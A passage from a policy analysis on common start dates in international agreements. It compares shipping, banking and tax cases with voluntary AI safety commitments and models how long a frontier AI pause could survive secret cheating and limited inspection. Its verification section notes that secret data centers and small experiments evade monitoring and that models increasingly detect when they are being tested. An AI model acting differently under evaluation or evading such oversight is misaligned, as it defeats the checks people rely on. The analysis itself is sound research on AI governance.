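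Shipowners still worried about cheats. The country where a ship is registered and the countries whose ports it visits can both enforce the limit, but neither can easily tell what the ship burned in mid-ocean. *2020 Global Sulphur Cap*, by the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), which represents shipowners, also describes a loophole. A ship registered in a country outside the agreement could sail to a port in another such country and, in theory, never be inspected under the rules.

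ICS and other shipowners' associations persuaded the IMO to close both gaps. Since 1 March 2020, ships without scrubbers have not been allowed even to carry high-sulfur fuel in their fuel tanks. The ship-certification company DNV notes that an inspector can now detain a ship without finding out whether it used the fuel. The ban applies to ships from non-member countries as soon as they enter a member's port, and most of the world's ports belong to members. A shipowner therefore gains little by registering in a country that stayed out.

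The change went smoothly. IBIA, the ship-fuel industry's association, says in *IMO hails effective and successful 2020 sulphur limit* that the IMO credited the rule with a 70% cut in shipping's sulfur oxide emissions. More than 60,000 ships were trading in 2020, and the IMO received only 55 reports that a ship couldn't find compliant fuel, fewer than one per thousand ships. In March 2021, an IMO official also said that non-compliance was very rare and that port inspection bodies had sent encouraging reports (S&P Global, 2021).

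The 55 reports are better evidence about supply than about honesty, because a captain who cheats has no reason to file one. Enforcement also varied. Britain suspended routine port inspections in April 2020 because of the coronavirus, though it still inspected ships it had reason to suspect, Ship Technology reported. The emissions figure is more reassuring, because emissions could hardly have fallen by 70% if cheating had been common. The legal maximum fell further, by 86%, but many ships had already been burning fuel below the old maximum.

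Preparation also helped. Before the deadline, the IMO worked with governments, shipping companies and refiners, and drew up guidance and a standard form for ships that could not get the right fuel. Captains could use the form to report a shortage openly, which made it easier for inspectors to tell real shortages from cheating.

### The Basel III bank rules

A bank's capital is the money it can lose before it fails to repay depositors and other creditors. More capital makes a bank safer but usually less profitable, so a government that demands more than others do may put its own banks at a disadvantage. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, agreed on stricter common standards known as Basel III. The committee can't force its members to adopt them.

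The most troublesome part has been the rules on trading in shares, bonds and similar assets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) points out that banks can easily sell trading services across borders. A bank with lighter rules can therefore take business from foreign rivals. The committee adopted the first version in January 2016 and completed a revision in 2019. Its members agreed to apply the rules from 1 January 2022, then postponed the date by a year because of the pandemic.

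The later delays had more to do with foreign rivals. EU law set a start date of 1 January 2025 but let the Commission postpone the trading rules by up to two years if other countries fell behind. The United States had not adopted the rules or said clearly when it would, so the Commission postponed them by one year and then another. Most of the EU's other Basel III requirements took effect on time, as the European Commission (2025) stressed. The delay therefore mainly affected the business in which European banks were most exposed to foreign competition.

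Britain gave the same reason more bluntly in January 2025, when it postponed its Basel rules by a year after an earlier six-month delay. Its bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, wanted to wait until American plans and their timetable were clearer, and also cited "competitiveness and growth considerations", according to GTR's *UK regulator delays implementation of Basel 3.1*.

At the start of December 2026, the timetables for the trading rules were:

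- Canada and Japan had been applying them since 2024 or earlier.
- The EU planned to start on 1 January 2027, with temporary relief until 31 December 2029.
- Britain planned to start on 1 January 2027, but to wait until 1 January 2028 before applying the rules for banks that use their own risk models, according to the PRA.
- The United States had no final rules and no starting date.

Under the Commission's plan, the EU's rules would take effect on the new date of 1 January 2027, but no bank would have to hold more capital because of them for three years. After using up its two postponements, the Commission proposed a multiplier that would cancel out any rise in a bank's capital requirement for trading. The banking lobby AFME (2026) welcomed a measure that "effectively offsets increases" until 2029. The Commission adopted the proposal in June 2026, but the European Parliament and the member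 states were still reviewing it that summer and either could still object, according to LexBlog. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission was also preparing permanent changes to keep European banks level with American ones.

Waiting for others also changed what the rules required. One test checks whether a bank's risk model matches its traders' actual profits and losses. The EU decided that for three years it would use the test only for monitoring, because other countries had done something similar. In June 2026 the PRA proposed extending its own monitoring period from one year to three, partly to align Britain with other countries. Each regulator may have had good technical reasons, since some trading desks had failed the test even where their models weren't clearly at fault. But regulators that wait for their rivals can also copy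 their exceptions.

In the United States, the content of the rules was in dispute as well as the date. The 2023 proposal would have raised affected banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), or by as much as 20%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Banks lobbied hard against it. A new version in March 2026 would cut the largest banks' requirements by about 5%. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the central bank would finish the rules shortly. Portfolio reported that she expected this before the end of the year.

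The March version set no deadline for banks to comply. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the money and staff to start preparing. In shipping, by contrast, the early decision to keep the 2020 date gave companies that believed the date would hold a reason to prepare, and their preparations made it easier to keep.

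### The global minimum tax

If one country raises its corporate tax alone, companies may move their profits to a country with a lower rate. In October 2021 governments agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinational companies. Many governments began to apply it in 2024, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. They didn't all need to start on the same day, because the rules let countries that had adopted the minimum collect tax that other countries had left uncollected.

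Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The company pays $5 million there, which leaves $10 million to reach the minimum, ignoring various deductions. Three rules determine who collects it:

1. The low-tax country can collect the $10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the company has its headquarters can collect the money under the income inclusion rule.
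3. If the headquarters country hasn't adopted the minimum either, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

The company owes $15 million in total whichever country collects the rest, so a low-tax country that refuses to take part can't offer companies a lower bill and gives up $10 million it could have collected. In terms of the earlier model, the rules remove most of the gain from free-riding. They also protect governments that start early, because a company can't avoid the minimum just by moving its headquarters to a country that hasn't joined.

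The United States agreed to the plan in 2021 but never adopted the standard rules. It had its own minimum taxes, which it considered broadly equivalent, and it objected to foreign governments taxing American companies' profits under the second and third rules. Congress considered retaliating with section 899, which critics called a "revenge tax". After Congress dropped the measure in June 2025, the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large rich democracies, announced a compromise, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the G7 would exclude companies with American parents from both rules, on the grounds that American law already taxed their domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

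The wider, 147-member group behind the minimum tax approved the exemption on 5 January 2026, according to Danes's *Pillar Two* (2026). It covers financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, and at first only the United States qualified, as the accounting network RSM notes. Other countries can apply. Each government has to add the exemption to its own rules, and the EU has confirmed that it applies there, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026). The members will review the arrangement by 2029.

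The exemption weakened the tax without ending it. American companies still owe any domestic top-up tax in the countries where they earn their profits, and the full rules still apply to them for 2024 and 2025. In the example, the low-tax country can still collect the $10 million from an American company. If it chooses not to, other countries can no longer collect it, and what the company pays depends on American law. The threat to tax outsiders worked less well against the United States than it would have against a small tax haven, because the United States could threaten to retaliate with taxes of its own.

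### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

American voters choose a president through the Electoral College. Each state has a number of electoral votes, and nearly all states give all of theirs to the candidate who wins the state. A candidate can therefore become president with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent. A state could instead give its electoral votes to the nationwide winner, but doing so alone would be risky. A mostly Democratic state that did this would help elect any Republican who won nationwide, while Republican states would not do the same for a Democrat.

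The compact deals with this risk through a threshold. Each member state passes a law promising its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but the law has no effect until the member states hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election by themselves. Other states can then go on as before and the popular vote winner will still become president, so the compact doesn't need to penalize them for staying out.

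Virginia joined the National Popular Vote compact in April 2026, bringing the membership to 18 states and the District of Columbia (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become*). Together they have 222 electoral votes. *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, on the campaign's website, gave the same count in June 2026 and said 48 more were needed. The compact therefore has 82% of the votes it needs, and it has not yet changed how any state chooses its electors. Maryland passed the first of these laws in 2007 and has not had to act alone in the nearly two decades since.

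The threshold gives states that dislike the idea no reason to join. Democrats lead all 19 member jurisdictions, according to Sutherland and Lee (2026). The missing 48 votes will probably have to come partly from states where Democrats don't reliably hold power, and some Republicans there may oppose a national vote however many other states accept it. States that dislike the idea don't have an assurance problem, because they aren't waiting for others to join.

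The compact may still fail after its members reach 270 electoral votes. NTD's *Virginia Joins Compact Endorsing Popular Presidential Vote* reports that John Fishwick, a former federal prosecutor, expects a serious constitutional challenge. A state might also want to leave when polls suggest that its preferred candidate will lose the national vote. The compact therefore delays any withdrawal made in the last six months of a presidential term until the next president has qualified for office. But no state has yet had to follow this rule in an election, so nobody knows how well it would work.

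### What made the dates hold

| Case | Fear of going first | Date or threshold | What happened | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Foreign rivals keep selling CFCs | 1 January 1989, with 11 parties and two-thirds of consumption | Started on time; later cuts came early | Trade limits, substitutes, and money and extra time for developing countries |
| Shipping sulfur limit | Rivals burn cheaper fuel | 1 January 2020 | Started on time; 70% cut in sulfur oxide emissions | Port inspections, a ban on carrying the old fuel, and enough new fuel |
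| Basel III trading rules | Foreign banks need less capital | 1 January 2022 at first | EU and Britain now at 2027; no US date | A US decision; Basel has no penalty for delay |
| Global minimum tax | Companies shift profits abroad | From 2024, country by country | Went ahead; partial exemption for US groups from 2026 | Power to tax profits that others left undertaxed |
| National Popular Vote compact | Other states keep backing their own winners | 270 electoral votes | 222 so far; not in force | More states, and probably a win in court |

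In both cases where the date held, compliance was fairly visible and outsiders were at a disadvantage. Under Basel, everyone could see that the United States had not adopted the trading rules, but the other members had no agreed way to penalize it. Seeing a rival delay gave them a reason to delay too. Visibility thus seems to help a date hold only when members can respond to noncompliance.

Five cases can't prove this, especially since the two successes had other advantages. CFC users had substitutes, and shipowners could buy cleaner fuel or install scrubbers. Neither agreement had a holdout as important to it as the United States is to banking. Perhaps both succeeded less because of the penalties than because compliance turned out to be affordable.

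The evidence about large parties is more consistent. When the United States hesitated over Basel, the EU and Britain waited for it. When the United States refused the standard minimum tax, the others went ahead and later exempted it. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by binding no one until countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. A similar threshold might have reassured European regulators about Basel, but it could also have let the United States delay everyone, including Canada and Japan, which did not wait.

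### How frontier AI differs

The sulfur limit covers 60,000 ships, while an AI agreement would cover far fewer companies. That should make negotiation and inspection easier, but it also makes each holdout more important. A shipowner who cheats adds a little pollution, whereas a frontier developer that keeps racing can take customers and investors from all the others. Since so many of the leading developers are American, an AI agreement that the United States refused to join would start in much the same position as the Basel rules. Judging by the minimum tax, other countries would also find it hard to keep up penalties against American companies if Washington threatened to retaliate.

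Some AI safety rules are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, and outside evaluators can confirm that they tested a model before its release. A limit on the pace of research is much harder to check. Inspectors can sample a ship's fuel tank, and scientists can detect CFCs in the atmosphere, but a developer can use a new model internally for months before outsiders learn that it exists. An AI version of the carriage ban would forbid something that inspectors can easily find, such as an unregistered cluster of advanced chips, so that they wouldn't have to prove what the developer had used it for.

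The greatest difference between AI and these fields may be speed. Developed countries phased out CFCs more than eight years after signing the Montreal Protocol, and shipping companies had over three years' notice that the 2020 date would stand. The EU's trading rules for banks are due to start eleven years after the Basel Committee adopted the first version. According to Amodei, leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a short wait for a slow member could change who is ahead. A 0.50% sulfur limit also means the same thing however late it starts, unlike a limit on the computing power used to train a model.

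## Common dates in AI so far

Leading AI companies have signed at least four joint safety commitments since May 2024, two of which included dates. How much we can learn from those dates depends on whether the promised measure is burdensome, whether every company has the same deadline, whether any company's duty depends on what the others do, and whether outsiders can check compliance. Companies hardly need a common date for a measure that is easy to adopt, and a date does little to reassure a company's rivals if nobody can check whether the company met it.

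### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the main American developers, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In the framework, the company had to explain which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

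The commitments were voluntary, and companies faced no penalty for missing the date. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists them among the efforts that governments tried to improve in discussions on trust in AI at the Paris summit. About 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by then or soon afterwards, which matches GovAI's count of Anthropic and 11 followers.

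| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Published during 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| Published around the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Draft on time, final version late | xAI |
| Nothing comparable by then | The other eight, including Mistral and Zhipu |

The first three companies had already done what they promised, so the date can explain at most nine of the frameworks, though it probably explains most of those nine. Meta published on 3 February 2025, Microsoft and Amazon followed within about a week, and xAI released its draft on the day the summit opened. Rival companies are unlikely to have finished such similar documents in the same few days by chance.

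The date did less to improve the quality of the policies. xAI's draft applied only to models the company had not yet started developing, and it didn't explain how xAI would choose its safeguards. The company promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline as well, and published the final policy in August 2025, about six months after the summit.

Some of the eight companies that published no framework may no longer have thought the promise applied to them. Inflection AI, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the Seoul summit and had stopped competing to build the most advanced models. The others perhaps saw little to gain from publishing, and they could expect no punishment if they didn't. Fear of going first is a poor explanation for the eight companies' failure to publish, because a framework is a small burden and several rivals already had one.

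The frameworks that did appear by the deadline were hard to compare because the companies had promised quite different things. Meta said it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level and would stop developing one that reached "critical", but its framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Naver planned to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Magic, a small company that builds programming tools, would start full testing for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on a public programming test.

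Companies could also change their promises after the date. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The Seoul commitments didn't make any company's duties depend on its rivals, so Anthropic's new position in particular is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't contain. The commitments gave the other signatories no way to object.

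The Seoul date therefore worked fairly well for the companies that mattered most. But their task was easy, and they did it in public shortly before a summit where journalists and ministers would ask about it. We can't conclude that the same companies would meet a date for something that slowed their research.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the next dated commitment on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The document is one page long and describes four layers of control:

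1. Technical controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team, which checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which makes its own assessment of the controls.
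4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

The Accord is not a law. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Accord's text leaves room for a law later, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) from The Western Journal, a conservative outlet.

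#### The December milestones

Nine weeks later, on 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House then announced four dated milestones. The quotations below are from its statement, as reported by CNA (2026) and by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Milestone | Date | The White House's wording |
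|---|---|---|
| Internal team and external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" |
| Plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | announce "a roadmap and timeline" |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to having in place" |
| Board committee's review of compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to have" the committee meet |

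The last two milestones have the same date, but one is a firmer commitment than the other. A company that has no minimum standards on 31 January will have broken a commitment, while one whose board committee hasn't met will only have missed an aim. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the news site Semafor in calling the deadlines "binding", but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. "Binding" is also a strange word for something a company only aims to do under a voluntary agreement.

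The first layer, the technical controls, still has no starting date. The companies have until 31 December to say when they will introduce them. LaCasse describes internal controls as due by 31 January, but the White House mentioned only minimum *standards* for them. A company could have a satisfactory document by that day and still be a year away from running the monitoring described in it.

The order of the dates also limits what the first board reviews can find. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the auditor has a month before the board committee is due to meet. None of the milestones requires the auditor to finish an assessment by then or publish one afterwards. The committees will probably spend much of their first meetings confirming that the new team exists and that the company has hired an auditor.

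#### One date, six versions

All six companies share the four layers and the four milestones. They also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Each company decides most of the rest for itself. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a method of testing. Even the phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean either one minimum for all six or a separate minimum that each company sets for itself.

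A common date removes the disadvantage of going first only if everyone adopts roughly the same measure. Suppose one company hires an auditor for two weeks to check that its alarms work, and another gives its auditor three months and access to unreleased models. Both meet the deadline, but the second has taken a much greater risk with its secrets and used more of its engineers' time, so it is still at a disadvantage, as if it had gone first.

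The milestones also require more of some companies than of others. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, and the Accord allows "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic may have had little left to do to meet that requirement. OpenAI had also promised to admit evaluators. The date may matter more for Google, Meta and xAI, whose leaders made no such promise in September. An internal team and a board committee would cost little for all six companies. None of the four layers limits how fast a company does research, so Gan expects the race to continue.

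No company's duty under the Accord depends on what the others do. According to The Western Journal, the signatories said they were committed to the controls "[r]egardless of whether this is required of companies". If one of them never hires an auditor, the other five have still promised to keep theirs, and the Accord doesn't set out how they should respond. It also gives them no assurance about outsiders. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and no Chinese developer is a party.

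#### Who would notice a missed date

Outsiders will be able to check some of this. The roadmap for technical controls is the only part companies have to announce, but they can easily name their auditor and say when their board committee met. Outsiders will find it much harder to see whether an internal team has the authority to stop a dangerous training run. A committee of each company's own board will formally judge whether the company has complied.

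The task force might also check whether companies keep their word. Trump created it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from 4 October, the 120 days end on 1 February 2027, the day after the second deadline. The task force could therefore list in its report the companies that had kept their word, although nobody has promised that it will.

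Andrew Ferguson, another of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor would risk legal action, while one that openly missed the date would probably suffer only embarrassment.

By early December neither date had arrived. There is some reason to expect that the companies will meet them at least formally, because all six had published a framework or a draft around the time of the Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul. But they might still fall short as xAI did, when it met the Seoul deadline with a document that covered none of its current models.

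### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. The leaders of France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). So did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, and four research and civil society groups. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when the Canadian technology site BetaKit reported on the call. It remains open to new signatories.

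The prime ministers of Britain and Japan and the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but none of their countries was on the first list of signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that countries could supervise models in different ways.

The promises are more detailed than the Accord's. ABC Color's account of the French presidency's statement divides them among the signatories:

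- Developers will publish the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- Governments, developers and researchers together will create a common framework for evaluating models. They will publish the results that aren't sensitive in a standard format, in a repository open to everyone.

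A common framework and a public repository would solve two of the Accord's problems. Companies would adopt roughly the same measure, and anyone could see whose results were missing. If OpenAI's latest model appeared in the repository and Mistral's didn't, journalists could see that without an inspector.

But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable or system of sanctions. A company that wants to avoid going first can sign and wait for the others to start. The call says that no state or company can manage all the risks alone, but no signatory's promise depends on anyone else's. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to publish evaluation results, while Google and Meta, which compete with them for the same customers, would not. That gives the two signatories a reason to delay, and nobody can call them late because no date was set.

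It is hard to judge how much the common framework would burden the signatories until they have written it. A summary of known risks would add little to what the law already requires of large developers in California. Independent testing that delayed each release by a month would be a much greater burden, but the call mentions no such delay.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent of the four commitments is the least demanding. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and further private talks produced ten principles, which the Ditchley Foundation published on 4 December. According to LaCasse, the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the principles say AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that caution with frontier AI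 is common sense, and that humans must stay in control because the "stakes are ultimate".

These principles are statements of values and don't appear to set any dates. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) says their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis praising the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation". A company can't be late in adopting a value like prudence if no date is set, and its rivals can't easily show that it hasn't adopted it.

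At the launch, OpenAI's George Osborne said that AI companies had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", IT-Online reported. Taken literally, this would limit the pace of research, the most burdensome measure that developers have discussed. But Osborne didn't specify a pace, and the principles don't require one.

### Four commitments compared

| Commitment | Is it costly? | Is the date common? | Does a duty depend on others? | Can outsiders check? |
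|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Little, though the promise not to build some models could be | Yes, February 2025 | No | Yes for publication, much less for following the framework |
| The Accord | Moderately, mainly the auditor | Yes, but technical controls have no start date | No | Partly |
| Paris call | Unclear until the common framework exists | No date | No | Yes, if the repository opens |
| Dumfries House | Very little as written | No date | No | Hardly |

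None of the four makes any company's duty conditional on its rivals'. That is surprising, because the same companies say their rivals keep them from doing more, and a conditional promise would not bind them if the rivals refused. Perhaps the companies left conditions out because the measures were easy enough to adopt without them. Governments may also have wanted agreements that could take effect at once, and a condition would have given each company a reason to wait.

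The companies have also accepted dates mainly for producing documents, hiring people and holding meetings. These are the easiest things to finish by a given day and the least likely to drive customers away. So nobody has yet tried a common date for a measure, such as a month of outside testing before each release, that would seriously disadvantage the first company to adopt it.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI. Leaders would ratify it at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, WSOC-TV reported. The agreement could include the United States and China, the two G20 members missing from the Paris call. But November 2027 would be the date for agreeing the measures, and Burnham has not said when anyone would have to start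 following them.

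## What a common date leaves unsolved

Suppose the United States and China agreed to pause frontier AI research from 1 January. The common date would spare both countries from going first, but each would then be tempted to continue in secret, because secret research gains a country most when its rival has stopped. In the five-actor model, the exposure cost falls to zero and the free-riding gain reaches its maximum when everyone has adopted. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties then keep to the agreement only if they fear a penalty, and a penalty can't deter cheating that nobody would notice in time.

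### Cheating after the date

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to the paper on three racing developers, calculates how long two rival countries could sustain such a pause. One country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop trying to make AI more capable but continue safety research and keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Twice the computing power doesn't make research twice as fast, so each country's capacity for research doubles only once a year.

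The new chips let a follower that cheats catch up faster. If the follower secretly resumes research on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7. After two years, the gap in capability looks the same as on the first day, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and restart its own research.

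#### Why the example ends at month 18.9

Gan gives each country the same payoffs. Pausing together is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats without being discovered in time gets 3.2, while its rival, which keeps waiting, gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its research because racing is better for it than waiting, and the cheater then gets only 1.0.

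Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average about 2.5, the payoff from complying. If monitoring produces an average of *m* discoveries a month and the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Deterring the follower therefore requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. At the start, when *w* is 12, a chance of discovery of about 3% each month is enough.

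Monitoring at level *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Before that reduction, pausing yields 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.9 months, the shortest response time at which the countries can deter cheating without ending up worse off than if they raced. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, more monitoring would still deter cheating, but it would lower the countries' payoffs by more than cooperation raises them.

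| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and relies on its own research | Never holds |

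The 31.8-month figure is a limit of the calculation. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Even when the pause can hold, an open race remains a second equilibrium. Monitoring therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which each party is willing to pause if it expects the others to, so a common date is useful again.

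#### What the example assumes

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and did not estimate them. In the model, every discovery is true and public, and a country that starts cheating can't stop. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If the growth in computing power shortens this response time too, the pause could hold only until month 12.4.

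The model also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule at month 36, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. If only being first to build such AI matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The payoffs also assume less danger than the scenario used in the rest of the paper, in which a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, if the leading country caught its rival cheating, it would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat becomes more credible as months of safety research make racing less dangerous. In that scenario, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

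The 18.9 months are therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The shrinking response time is a more reliable result, because it appears in every version Gan tried that gave the countries any time to respond. It means inspections can become too slow even if they work as well as before. Discovering cheating within ten months is soon enough on the first day of the pause but too late a year into it.

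Even a short-lived agreement can be valuable, though. In Gan's main simulation, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. The countries could agree to a short pause and renew it only if inspections had kept up. They could also limit purchases of new chips, which would directly help the agreement last longer. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, which is a long time to rely on the monitoring in Gan's baseline.

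#### What inspectors can and cannot check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 ways to check or support compliance with limits on AI research. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped draft a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence, but he remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

Inspectors would have the best chance of checking large training runs in data centers they already know about. They could review the code for new methods, perhaps with software that reports only violations, to protect trade secrets. Such reviews would also hinder secret projects. A hidden team might discover a better method on a few chips, but it would risk exposure by using it for a large training run in a monitored data center.

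Small experiments are much harder to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, which makes the researchers easier to detect.

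Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult problem. Inspectors can't monitor chips they don't know about, so whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to find them. Today only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, which makes it hard to recruit a team without anyone noticing. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a secret project will need chips but very few people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers.

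Testing finished models can help, since an unexplained jump in ability suggests that somebody has broken the rules. But it can't prove compliance, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and inspectors can't test a model whose existence they don't suspect.

Governments could set up some of these checks quickly, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and signed statements from employees. Methods for proving what a chip is doing still need a lot of research. Governments must also be willing to use the powers they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has ever done so.

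In Gan's example, a one-in-three chance that inspectors discover cheating in time is enough to deter it. But Scher gives no detection rates, so nobody can yet say whether these methods would achieve even that. Deterrence also works only if a government judges its chances correctly. With a one-in-three chance of timely discovery, a government that cheated anyway would escape it about two times in three.

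### Those who never join

A developer that never signs can ignore the common date. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the members are and how quickly the measure reduces their lead. If members hold each model back for a month of testing but continue their research meanwhile, an outsider six months behind will still be five months behind when the model comes out. If members pause their research instead, the outsider can keep gaining until it catches up.

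In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that pauses alone. The follower slows down as it closes the gap because it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and has fewer new ones left to copy. An outsider that does more of its own research doesn't slow down in this way. The table uses Gan's formula for an outsider that relies entirely on its own research, and shows how many months the members could pause before it caught up.

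| Members' lead | Outsider has equal computing power | A quarter as much | A sixteenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| 6 months | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13.4 |
| 12 months | 7.0 | 12.0 | 19.0 |

A year's lead over an equally well-equipped outsider therefore allows a pause of only seven months. An outsider that could also copy the members' ideas would catch up sooner than the table suggests, so members can safely pause for longer if they guard their research. In Gan's main example, halving the rate at which ideas spread lets the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12.

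#### Slowing down while an outsider races

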